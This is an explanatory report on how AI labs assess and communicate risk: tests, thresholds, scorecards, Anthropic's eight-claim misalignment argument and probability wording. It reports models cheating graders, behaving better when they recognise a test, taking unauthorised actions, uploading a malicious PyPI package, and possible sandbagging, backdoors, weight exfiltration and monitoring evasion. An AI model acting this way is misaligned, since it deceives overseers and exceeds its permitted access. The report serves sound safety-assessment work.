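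Trend lines fail if an ability appears suddenly, and Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its August assessment of misalignment. Asking people for forecasts doesn't solve this problem, because they may disagree. In February, people at Anthropic could not agree on how likely automated research was to cause a catastrophe. A team that records its forecasts can at least check later whose were accurate.

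### Tests of behaviour

Besides testing a model's capabilities, testers study how it tends to behave by putting it in simulated situations where it could deceive someone, misuse its access or help with something harmful. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, describe simulations in which models secretly changed code, assisted users with fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence later decisions. Anthropic also has one model investigate another across many conversations. In testing a variant of Opus 4.6 that refuses fewer requests, Anthropic found that the variant was significantly more cooperative when told in its instructions that it had already copied its own weights out of the company.

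Such tests can prove that a behaviour is possible, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it will occur, because testers choose the scenarios and many of these are strange. The absence of a behaviour in tests is even weaker evidence that it can't occur, since a model may behave well in a thousand tests and badly in a situation that no tester imagined.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Its good behaviour can then be misleading, just as a driving test shows that a person can drive safely but not whether they usually do. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because the model may simply do what it has learned that tests usually reward.

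An experiment in the August report, which thezvi describes, shows that this can change results. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue reward, so that it often cheated graders instead of doing the task properly. The researchers then gave it a coding test that encourages this kind of cheating. When they presented the test as an evaluation of cheating, the model cheated significantly less and often wrote in its reasoning that this was the desired behavior. The same framing had no significant effect on the model before this training. The testers got misleadingly good results from the model that cheated most, so a clean result may be least reliable for the models most likely to cheat.

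Evaluation awareness is hard to measure. Testers can count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it might be in a test, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's low-refusal variant of Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than the standard model. Because the models mostly brought up testing when they refused a request, Anthropic still expected both to recognise tests at a similar rate, which it called low but not trivial. Testers can also make scenarios more realistic, or compare how a model behaves when they tell it that it is in a test and when they don't, but neither method can guarantee that the model believed a simulation was real.

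### Incidents and real misuse

Incidents avoid part of this problem because the consequences are real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two sets from this summer. The first is the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, which were possible because a third party's test environment was misconfigured. In the second, Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave it internet access. In both cases the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, so the incidents are better evidence of the models' tendencies than of the risk the released versions pose to the public.

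Companies find incidents through staff reports, outside complaints and automatic monitoring. According to Mint, Anthropic's monitoring analysed more than a billion decisions in August by AI agents working inside the company, and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people look at around 50 of the highest-priority cases.

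People therefore see about one flagged transcript in 2,000, so what they find depends on whether the automatic stages pick the right ones. The second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, thezvi reports, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. A low incident count can mean that models behave well or that the filter is discarding the evidence. One reason to be wary of low counts is that Anthropic missed its own test incidents until it went back through old records.

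Another kind of evidence is records of real misuse by people outside the company. Anthropic gathers these through classifiers, later review of conversations, investigations of suspicious accounts, and searches for widely available jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards. A documented case can show that somebody tried to do harm, what help they wanted and which safeguard stopped them. The number of cases that went unnoticed remains unknown, especially on systems where the filters were off, as they were for months on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

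Risk teams have almost no past cases of the worst harms to study. Chemical and biological attacks have so far been rare and caused limited casualties. A few years without an AI-assisted catastrophe is weak evidence about an event that might happen once in decades. Even if an attacker had used a model, investigators would have to work out what that person could have done without it.

### Trials with people

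Researchers can answer that last question more directly by running a trial with human participants. They give one randomly chosen group an AI model and another only the internet, set both the same task and compare the results. The difference is called uplift. This is the right comparison for Anthropic's concern about known biological weapons, which is that models could help novices well beyond what the public internet already offers.

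Trials are slow, however, and a model may be out of date before the results are in. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they use harmless tasks that resemble parts of the process. Participants might also spend only an afternoon on a task, while a strongly motivated attacker could spend a year. A trial may find no uplift because the model doesn't help with the task or because participants didn't know how to use it, which is another form of weak elicitation.

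The method is easier to use for automated research, because the task itself is harmless. A company could randomly assign some tasks to staff with AI and some to staff without it, and measure how long they take. This would measure productivity better than asking people to guess, although it would slow down the staff working without AI. The experiment would also have to run long enough to include the ambiguous, weeks-long projects that models have struggled with most.

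### Contrary and missing evidence

A team with this many sources can nearly always find one that supports a low rating. It should record the evidence both for and against its conclusion and explain how it weighed the two. Anthropic did part of this in February by publishing the 0.613 score next to the 0.6 threshold. Readers could see that the test no longer supported the conclusion, which now relied heavily on the survey. That made METR's criticism of the survey more damaging.

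The team's conclusions need to account for the objections it lists. thezvi complained that at several points in the August report Anthropic "essentially concedes" his objections, then reaches conclusions that don't reflect them. The team could prevent this by recording, beside each contrary finding, how much it changed their estimate or why it didn't.

The risk team should also record what evidence it could not obtain. In February, Anthropic disclosed that some participants in the staff survey had used versions of Opus 4.6 that were not final. It also said that technical limits had forced it to test Claude Gov, its model for classified government work, with a simpler setup, and that it did not think this made an important difference. Leadership can act on such a note, for instance by funding the proper test before the next report. By contrast, Anthropic counted the missing survey answer as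 a no, so readers of the summary could not tell that the question was still open.

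## How evidence becomes a stated level of risk

The risk team has to turn its test scores, survey answers and incident records into a conclusion that an executive can read in a minute. Often this is only a word or two, such as "low" or "very low". AI companies have reached such conclusions by grading models on a fixed scale, by deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, or by arguing from a set of claims to an overall judgement.

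### OpenAI's scorecard

In 2023, OpenAI planned to keep a scorecard covering four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy (a model's ability to act and acquire resources by itself), and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A fifth row was for "unknown unknowns", meaning risks that nobody had identified yet. Each row had one grade for the risk before safeguards and another for the risk after them, on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI illustrated the format with an invented model:

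| Category | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Low |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Low | Low |
| Persuasion | Medium | Low |
| Model autonomy | Medium | Low |
| Unknown unknowns | Low | Low |

For the first grade, testers were to draw out the model's full abilities using every method they knew of, including tailored prompts and fine-tuning for the misuse in question. They would then run the same tests on a version with safeguards. In the illustration, the model without safeguards is about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece, which is graded "medium", and safeguards reduce its persuasiveness to that of a low-quality article.

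The scorecard's main strength was that each grade had a consequence, so an executive could quickly see what the rules permitted. A model graded "high" before safeguards needed tighter security. OpenAI could release a model graded "medium" or lower after safeguards, and could keep developing one graded "high" or lower.

It is less clear how a test result becomes a grade. For example, OpenAI illustrated "low" cybersecurity risk with a hypothetical result in which professionals using GPT found less than "X%" more bugs than professionals without it. This was only a template, but choosing X is the hard part. OpenAI called its estimates of the levels and thresholds "speculative".

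The grades also describe what a model can do, and leave out how likely a catastrophe is. A model reached "medium" in cybersecurity if, for instance, it more than doubled the speed of skilled attackers at key tasks. It reached "critical" if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in all software projects without human help. To turn either grade into a probability of catastrophe, the team would have to estimate how many people would attack, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. For the same reason, a "medium" in persuasion need not be as dangerous as a "medium" in cybersecurity.

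Rerunning the tests to grade a model after safeguards detects only safeguards that change how the model responds. OpenAI suggested that restricting a model to trusted users could lower its grade, but this restriction wouldn't change the model's score on a hacking test. The team would have to judge separately how well the company chooses its users and protects their accounts.

OpenAI's rules applied as soon as any one category rose, so three "low" grades could not cancel out a "critical". This is sensible, but it misses risks that come from a combination of abilities. OpenAI acknowledged that the categories were likely to interact and that it had grouped risks partly for convenience. Suppose a model is graded "medium" in persuasion because it writes good phishing messages, and "medium" in cybersecurity because it helps attackers exploit the access they gain. Together, these abilities might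 let a criminal carry out a whole attack, but the scorecard would still show two "medium" grades and OpenAI could release the model.

The row for unknown unknowns is the oddest, because a team has no basis for grading risks it hasn't found. It can describe how hard it looked for new kinds of risk, and a few sentences about that search would be more informative than "low".

### Threshold decisions

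In its newer Capabilities Reports, OpenAI asks only whether a model has crossed a threshold and judges the residual risk separately. This is easier for a risk team than grading everything on one scale, and fixing the threshold in advance makes it harder for the company to lower the standard after seeing the results.

A team can also base its risk rating on whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 could not replace its researchers and inferred that the risk from automated research was very low. This rating depends on two inferences, that the model is below the threshold and that a model below the threshold poses very low risk. Readers tend to concentrate on the first, but the second can be wrong even if the first is right. For example, AI could accelerate research before fully automating it, as METR pointed out.

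The result can also depend on the burden of proof. Suppose a team thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. The company would not have to treat the model as having crossed it under a policy that requires this only when a crossing is probable, but it would under a policy that requires this unless the team can rule a crossing out. OpenAI took the second approach in August when it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. An executive who hears only that a model is "below the threshold" needs to know which standard the team used.

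A threshold also discards information. A team that declares a threshold crossed only when the probability is above 50% would treat a model with a 1% chance of having crossed it the same as one with a 49% chance. The difference matters for planning because the second model's successor will probably cross the threshold. Reporting the estimated distance from the threshold, with its uncertainty, would preserve that warning.

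### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

No single threshold seems suitable for misalignment, because the danger depends on a model's goals and surroundings as well as its abilities. Anthropic therefore made a structured argument in its August report. The report considered the threat of a model with powerful access inside an organisation using that access to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. For example, the model might alter the results of safety research.

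Anthropic listed eight pathways to such harm. A model could quietly put less effort into safety research or actively sabotage particular projects. It could help a future misaligned model by planting backdoors in code or poisoning training data. It could copy its own weights to outside computers, or keep running inside the company without authorisation. Outside Anthropic, it could undermine research at another AI developer or decisions in a major government.

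The approach grew out of the company's 2025 trial, which took six months and used information from hundreds of people, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025). Safety researchers had usually thought of three ways to argue that a model is safe: it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, it lacks the goals, or safeguards would stop it. Bowman found this way of thinking inadequate for today's models, which could already do "a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring. If one of the three arguments were strong enough, a company could rely on it alone. Otherwise it has to combine partial reassurances and know how they fit together.

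The first of the trial report's three main claims was that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks. By August 2026, Anthropic's argument had eight claims and began with a much narrower one about what models could do without being caught. The table gives the eight claims in simplified wording.

| Claim | Anthropic's conclusion | Basis or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Allows Anthropic to treat a lack of evidence of misalignment as reassuring |
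| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Misbehaviour so far has been concerning but not catastrophic |
| 3 | Unknown severe misalignment that is pervasive is very unlikely | Earlier models, training experiments, the training process and the alignment assessment |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that depends on context is low | Similar evidence, but weaker, and the difficulty of causing a catastrophe |
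| 5 | Safeguards will likely prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | A model would probably have to try several times, giving staff chances to catch it |
| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | A fallback in case Claim 3 is wrong |
| 7 | The threat modelling is sufficient | Anthropic's search for other pathways |
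| 8 | Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Hidden changes are difficult to make, and few people would want to make them |

Covert capabilities are abilities that would let a model deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. Misalignment is pervasive if it affects a model's behaviour across a wide range of inputs, and context-dependent if it appears only in particular situations, which makes it easier to miss.

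For each kind of misalignment, the argument has roughly this form:

Expected harm = (chance that the misalignment exists) × (harm if nothing stops it) × (chance that safeguards fail)

For known misalignment, Anthropic can't rely on the first factor, because it has already seen models misbehave. It has to rely on the harm being limited (Claim 2) and the safeguards working (Claim 5). For unknown pervasive misalignment, Anthropic gives no separate rating for how much harm it would do and is only somewhat optimistic about stopping it, so the assessment depends almost entirely on the first factor (Claim 3). For unknown context-dependent misalignment, Claim 4 covers the first two factors together and Claim 5 covers the third. Anthropic then adds the risk from pathways it may have missed and the risk from people who deliberately make a model misaligned, and argues that both are low.

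Writing the argument this way lets a critic accept seven claims and dispute the eighth. Critics can do some of this without the company's raw data. METR's relatively brief *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the internal version of the report.

### The claims that carry the most weight

Claim 1 matters most, although it does not appear in the formula. Much of Anthropic's evidence is that it looked for severe misalignment and didn't find any. This is reassuring only if Anthropic would probably have found severe misalignment if it existed.

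How much a clean result lowers the estimated risk depends on how often the assessment would catch a real problem, which can't be determined from the result itself. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous hidden goals, and that Anthropic's assessment never raises a false alarm. If the assessment would catch such goals 80% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2%. If it would catch them only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 7%.

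A post on Redwood Research's blog examined the same step in Anthropic's April argument about Mythos Preview, which depended on what Anthropic called the "reliability of the assessment". According to the post, current assessments weren't critical, because models of that level seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. In the example above, if the starting chance were 1% instead of 10%, even the weaker assessment would leave it below 1%. But this defence weakens as models improve, and a company that relies on it should say that the reassurance comes more from the starting assumption than from the tests.

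To support Claim 1, the team has to consider several abilities separately. In its April analysis, Anthropic examined the ability to reason opaquely (in ways a reader can't follow in the model's written text), keep secrets, and act carefully and decisively. A model probably needs all of these abilities to carry out long-term sabotage unnoticed, but it might need much less to do one harmful thing and avoid an obvious explanation.

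One of this summer's incidents casts some doubt on the claim. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most people install Python software. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, but it had clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and its actions were consistent with knowing this. Anthropic found the transcript and published it, so any concealment failed, but the incident suggests that taking a model's written reasoning at face value could mislead a monitor.

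Claim 3 matters nearly as much, because the fallback is weak. Anthropic devoted about twelve pages of its report to Claim 3 and less than one to Claim 6. It offered four lines of support for Claim 3. It judged that its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment each made unknown pervasive misalignment "unlikely", and that its experiments with deliberately misaligned models and its examination of the training process each made it "somewhat unlikely". From these, Anthropic concluded that such misalignment was "very unlikely".

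Weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they can fail separately. Anthropic's good experience with earlier models and a clean assessment of the new one share a weakness, because both are less reassuring if models can hide misalignment well. The experiments have a different weakness. Anthropic found that the models it had deliberately made misaligned were not subtle, but a model that became misaligned by accident might behave differently. Anthropic was also less confident in the experiments after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

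Claim 5 has a similar structure. For harms that the company can still reverse, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, some of them where staff or automated systems were watching, and that they would notice at least one and the company would then fix the problem. Mediocre monitoring would be good enough if the model made many independent attempts. With a 10% chance of catching each attempt, it would have an 88% chance of catching at least one of twenty.

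But if a model repeatedly uses the same gap in the monitoring, the twentieth attempt may be no easier to detect than the first. And for harms that the company can't reverse, such as a model copying its weights to an outside computer, even one success may be too many. Anthropic therefore covers irreversible harms in a separate sub-claim, and still thinks they are likely to be prevented. Another sub-claim covers quiet underperformance across many tasks, which is hard to detect because no single action stands out. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself.

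Claims 7 and 8 are less developed. A team can't measure how many other pathways it failed to imagine, though it can explain how it searched for them. Claim 8 depends partly on judgements about people's motives. Anthropic thinks an insider or attacker would find it hard to build a lasting hidden goal into a model undetected and would rarely have a reason to try. That seems plausible for most employees but less convincing for a government or criminal group that wants to control a widely used model. A good argument would treat those cases separately.

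Anthropic admits four main limitations. Models may have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than it believes. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. When Anthropic published the report, it also had not reviewed the transcripts of the incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during the UK AI Security Institute's test. This leaves a direct gap in Claim 2, which is about misalignment that Anthropic already knows of.

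### Why dependence between claims matters

The limitations are harder to deal with because some of them affect several claims at once. The example below, again with invented numbers, shows how this happens.

Suppose a risk team estimates a 0.05 chance that a model has dangerous goals, a 0.2 chance that it could act on them unnoticed, and a 0.1 chance that the remaining safeguards fail. It multiplies them:

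0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.001

The chance that all three happen is one in 1,000. Now suppose that whatever lets the model act unnoticed also makes the safeguards less effective. Perhaps it understands how the company's monitoring works. The safeguards might fail 10% of the time in general, but 50% of the time against a model like this one. The calculation becomes:

0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.005

The risk is five times as high, although the team hasn't changed its estimate of the model's goals or its ability to act unnoticed. The original mistake was to use the safeguards' general failure rate instead of their failure rate when the model already has dangerous goals and can act on them unnoticed. The right product is P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B), which equals P(A) × P(B) × P(C) only if A, B and C are independent.

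A shared cause can affect more than one factor. Suppose the model's understanding of its situation also lets it behave well in tests, so the team should have put the chance of dangerous goals at 0.1. The estimate is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01, ten times the original.

In Anthropic's argument, an unusually perceptive model could be a shared cause of this kind, making Claims 3 and 5 wrong at once. Such a model might recognize when it is being evaluated, which weakens Claim 3. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic also thought models might understand their oversight better than researchers believe, and so be more able to exploit gaps in monitoring, which would weaken Claim 5.

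Dependence can also lower the risk. If the kinds of training that produce dangerous goals also tend to produce clumsy, obvious misbehaviour, safeguards will work better than average against models with those goals. The team therefore has to say which causes could affect several claims and in which direction, rather than simply add a safety margin for dependence.

Splitting an argument into many steps makes the risk harder to estimate. Ten steps with a probability of 0.5 each give a combined probability of about one in 1,000, but the true figure could be far higher if the steps overlap or the model could bypass some of them. A low estimate reached by multiplying many moderate probabilities deserves more suspicion than one that relies on a few well-tested steps.

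A risk team can check its rating by assuming that the most important claim is false and working through the argument again. For the August report, the team would assume that Mythos 5 can hide its behaviour well, then see which other claims still had support. If the rating jumped from "low" to "high", leadership would know that better research on covert capabilities was worth more than another round of ordinary behavioural tests.

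### Numbers or words

Anthropic states its claims in words, and the multiplication above needs numbers. Some researchers think AI risk assessment should use numbers more often.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) is a pilot study in which experts used results from Cybench, a public test of hacking skill, to estimate probabilities in a risk scenario. The study found the method promising but in need of improvement. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. It divides each attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage.

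Their estimates came partly from a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see how the group answered and can then revise their own. The researchers also used language models to simulate experts. They combined the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from the range of estimates to show how uncertain the final result is.

Suppose such a model uses these invented numbers: 100 groups each make two attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI increases the number of groups to 150 and the success rate to 10%, the expected damage rises to $30 million. An executive can see that the higher success rate contributes more to the increase than the additional groups do, and can compare the extra $20 million a year with the cost of a safeguard, neither of which is possible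 if the report only says that the risk has risen from "low" to "medium".

With numbers, people can also say exactly where they disagree. One expert might accept the damage estimate but think that the success rate will rise only to 6%. If two experts both call the risk "low", they may never discover that they disagree. A team can also check some of its numbers over time. Catastrophes will hopefully remain too rare to test its estimates of them, but it can record a probability that monitoring will catch a planted test case, or that the next model will exceed a certain score, and compare such predictions with the results.

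The argument for stating risk in words is that a number can look more precise than the evidence behind it. Cybersecurity researchers can start from records of real attacks and losses, but nobody has comparable records of catastrophes caused by AI models' own misaligned behaviour. If Anthropic published a figure of 0.3%, newspapers would repeat it, and few readers would learn that an equally careful team could have arrived at 0.03% or 3%. Executives might also treat the number as a measurement and stop asking about the argument behind it.

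Simulated experts don't solve this problem. If they learned from the same papers as the human experts, their agreement may add little evidence. Scores from saturated tests are also a poor starting point.

These objections are good reasons to avoid a single precise figure, but they don't justify avoiding numbers altogether. An estimate such as "between one in 10,000 and one in 100, with the team split over whether models can evade monitoring" is imprecise, but it is much more useful to leadership than "low". For cyberattacks, a company could reasonably begin with a full numerical model. For misalignment, the evidence probably supports no more than rough ranges for the most important claims, and the team should explain why the ranges are so wide.

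### How people read probability words

Companies that keep describing risk in words need some confidence that readers will understand those words in the same way. The best-known evidence on whether readers do comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses fixed phrases for probabilities and publishes a table defining them.

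Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested whether readers understood these phrases as intended. They gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probabilities the phrases conveyed. The volunteers' answers differed considerably from the panel's definitions, even when they could consult them.

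Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) repeated the work on a much larger scale in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, with 25 samples from 24 countries in 17 languages. Some participants could consult the panel's table as they read the phrases, and others read sentences with the numerical range printed beside the phrase. People generally gave probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, so their estimates were too high for "very unlikely" and too low for "very likely". Printing the range in the sentence brought their answers closer to the intended meaning and helped them distinguish the phrases. The pattern was similar across countries and languages.

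The participants were mostly members of the public reading single sentences about the climate. An executive can ask the risk team what it meant, but "low risk" may be harder to interpret than "unlikely" because it can refer to the size of the harm as well as its probability. Still, a separate table of definitions was not enough for the participants, so a company that defines "low" on page 22 of a long report should repeat the definition wherever it gives the rating.

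US intelligence agencies have a standard for the same problem, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203, 2015). It also assigns a probability range to each phrase, but its ranges differ from the climate panel's.

| Phrase | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |

Even organisations with written definitions can mean different things by the same words. For example, an event with a 15% chance is "very unlikely" in an intelligence report but not in a climate report.

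ICD 203 also requires analysts to distinguish the likelihood of an event from their confidence in that judgement. Confidence depends on how good the basis for the judgement is, including the quality of the sources. Analysts may not state both in the same sentence, because readers could confuse them. A person might be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but have little confidence in an estimate that a new kind of cyberattack has a 5% chance of succeeding.

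### Anthropic's labels under these standards

Anthropic's eight claims contain no percentages, so readers have to supply their own. Claim 3 is that a model is "very unlikely" to have unknown severe pervasive misalignment. That would mean a chance of at most 10% under the climate panel's definitions, or 5% to 20% under ICD 203. Claim 6 is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to work. Neither scale includes that phrase, but if it means 55%, then using the ICD 203 range for Claim 3 gives a roughly 2% to 9% chance that the misalignment exists and safeguards would fail to stop a catastrophe it was about to cause.

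Anthropic surely means something smaller. The calculation also leaves out the chance that such a model would attempt a catastrophe and get close to succeeding, which Anthropic doesn't rate separately. But it shows that readers can't work out the overall rating from the claims, even if they accept them all.

Standard scales are also too coarse for catastrophes. The lowest range in ICD 203 is 1% to 5%, labeled "almost no chance" or "remote". For an event that could kill millions of people, the difference between one in 100 and one in 10,000 matters a great deal, but both are at or below the bottom of the scale. A company would do better with labels that each cover a factor of ten.

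Anthropic has been more careful about confidence, but it doesn't always separate it from likelihood. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk "very low, but not completely negligible" and said they were "moderately confident" that Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals. The second statement gives confidence without a likelihood, so they could have been moderately confident that the chance of such goals was below 1%, or below 20%. They explained that they called it a "risk report" because they were describing the risk as they saw it, without claiming to have met a fixed standard, which makes it more important to know what the words mean.

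### What an executive can learn from "low"

In August, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". An executive can learn from this that the team is more worried than before, and can expect to hear why. If the team rated another threat "very low" by the same standard, the executive also knows to discuss misalignment first.

Readers can learn much less from the words about how far the risk has moved. It may have doubled or become a hundred times greater. A label can even stay the same while the risk rises. In April, Anthropic rated Mythos Preview's risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and leadership most needs to know that the risk was higher.

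If a team reports only its average estimate of a risk, an executive can't tell whether the estimate rose because the danger grew or because the team became less sure of it. Suppose a team was almost certain that the risk was about 0.1%. It then finds a gap in its monitoring, and now thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%. Its average estimate is about 1%, ten times as high. The company may need to investigate the gap before doing anything about the model. If the estimate had risen because the model became more capable, the company might need new safeguards or a delay.

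An executive also needs to know what period the rating covers. If "low" means a 1% chance of catastrophe between one report and the next, and reports come every six months, then ten years at that level would mean an 18% chance of at least one catastrophe. If it means 1% over the whole life of a model, the ten-year chance would have to be worked out differently. Several "low" risks can also add up to a total that isn't low, and the word doesn't show whether the worst outcome is a thousand deaths or the end of civilisation.

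A rating may also rest on evidence that becomes available only after a decision. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6's sabotage risk was very low but not negligible, though it called several sub-claims weak. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been public for weeks without major incidents. An executive deciding whether to release the model would not have had that evidence, so the same rating could have had a noticeably weaker basis then.

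A more useful statement for leadership would separate the estimate, the confidence in it, and the main uncertainty behind it. With invented figures, it might read: "We estimate a 0.1% to 1% chance that misalignment in our current models contributes to a catastrophe in the next six months. Our confidence in this estimate is low, because we don't know how well the models can evade monitoring. If they can evade it reliably, our estimate rises to 5%." An executive who reads this can ask what it would take to find out how well the models can evade monitoring.

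## How findings become recommendations and plans

An executive who asks what the company should do about a risk needs a proposal specific enough to accept or reject. OpenAI's 2023 framework set its strictest requirements for proposals to change the framework itself.

### The case for change

Any team at OpenAI could propose such a change as a "case", with the new wording and the evidence on both sides. The SAG would assess the case, and its chair would pass it to leadership with draft next steps and the reasons for them.

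A team that has to write the new text must decide exactly what it wants. Leadership can agree that "we should take cyber risk more seriously" without changing anything, but it has to accept or reject a new definition. The team must also include the contrary evidence, so it looks for that evidence and leadership learns the change's possible downsides.

The wording of a risk threshold can affect whether a model meets it. In 2023, a model could reach OpenAI's "critical" level in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects". By August 2026, OpenAI required this only in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Astra, which OpenAI rated critical in September, met that description, but a model that can break into many systems can't necessarily break into all of them. Under the 2023 wording, Astra might have qualified only by the alternative route of planning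 and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

Supporters of changing "all" to "many" could argue that nobody can test a model on all software, and that a model able to break into half the world's power grids is dangerous enough. Opponents might argue that "many" is vaguer than "all", and that a lower threshold will trigger expensive safeguards sooner. I expect most people would favour the new wording, but a leadership team that saw both arguments would also know it had to decide how many systems count as "many".

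### Types of recommendation

Most findings call for something more modest than new rules. The table lists the main options, roughly in order of how disruptive they are.

| Recommendation | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| More testing | The result is unclear and the company has time | The model may become dangerous before the results arrive |
| Stronger filters and refusals | Members of the public could misuse the model | They block some legitimate work |
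| Tighter security | Theft or escape of the model would be dangerous | It takes a long time to build and slows researchers down |
| Limited release | Trusted users benefit from an ability that others could misuse | The company may choose the wrong users or fail to protect their accounts |
| Pause in deployment | No available safeguard makes release safe enough | Users wait, and the model may still be dangerous inside the company |
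| Pause in development | The model is dangerous even inside the company | Research stops, and competitors may continue |

Some options are narrower than these labels suggest. In 2023, OpenAI suggested removing dangerous material from training data, alerting the partners who distribute a model, and limiting access to a short list of named people. It also expected safety work to continue during a pause in development.

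OpenAI's instruction to keep measures targeted and treat a pause as the last resort makes practical sense. If hacking is a model's only alarming skill, filtering requests about hacking disrupts users much less than withholding the whole model. Executives may also stop listening to a team that recommends a pause every month. But a targeted measure protects only against misuse the team has foreseen.

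Treating a pause as a last resort should also not mean waiting to consider it until every other measure has been tried. Suppose a company has six months' notice of a danger and tries three smaller measures in turn, each taking two months. If all three fail, the company will consider a pause only when the danger has arrived. The team can avoid this by stating at the start which result would lead it to recommend a pause, and the date by which it needs that result.

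### Planning by lead time

To work out when a company has to begin building a safeguard, the team can count back from the date when it expects a model to cross the threshold:

Latest start = forecast date of the threshold − time to build the safeguard − margin

The margin allows for delays and for errors in the forecast. In OpenAI's 2023 scenario, the team forecasts that cyber risk will become "critical" in six months. Suppose the security upgrade that would bring the risk back down takes eight months to build, and the team wants a margin of one month. If today is month 0, the calculation is:

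6 − 8 − 1 = −3

The company should have started three months ago. If it starts today and everything goes well, the upgrade will be ready in month 8, two months after the threshold. It has several choices left:

- **Pause training now.** The upgrade is ready in month 8, but the model still needs six months of training, so it finishes in month 14.
- **Pause just before the threshold.** The company trains until nearly month 6, waits two months and finishes in about month 8. This saves six months, but only works if staff can tell when the model is about to cross.
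- **Build faster.** More staff might cut the eight months to six, which would leave no margin. Extra people can't do much about slow deliveries of hardware.
- **Use a temporary safeguard.** The company might be able to isolate the model and limit access to a few people within two months, then finish training it without releasing it.
- **Change the model.** The company could leave hacking material out of the training data, or train a weaker model.

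OpenAI's rules didn't allow it to carry on as planned, but they were unclear about when it had to stop. The general rule required safeguards "by the time we reach that risk level", which allows the company to pause just before the threshold. In the scenario, however, OpenAI doesn't continue training until the safeguards are in place. The two readings lead to completion dates six months apart in this example, so a recommendation to pause has to include when the pause should start.

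A single forecast date also leaves out a lot of uncertainty. Suppose the model is equally likely to cross the threshold at any time between month 3 and month 9. The single date would still be month 6, the middle of that range. A safeguard that is ready in month 8 has an 83% chance of being too late. A temporary one that takes four months still has a 17% chance of being too late, even though it would be two months early if the model crossed the threshold in month 6.

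A plan that aims for the middle of the range with no margin will be late half the time. To be late no more than one time in ten, the company would have to aim for month 3.6, so it should have begun the eight-month upgrade more than four months ago. The right margin depends on how often the company can tolerate being late, and that depends on what could happen before the upgrade is finished. Building too early may waste some money, but a model that can attack critical systems could do far more damage if it lacks adequate safeguards.

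The company can do the design work and order equipment with long delivery times now, then decide on the expensive parts after the next round of tests. It should also retest its existing models immediately, because if the new prompting technique in OpenAI's scenario also works on models already in use, there is no lead time for those models.

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

OpenAI planned an internal "preparedness roadmap" to keep ahead of such risks. Anthropic publishes its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and public policy. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), these goals should be ambitious but achievable, and Risk Reports must cover changes to the Roadmap and any goals the company missed.

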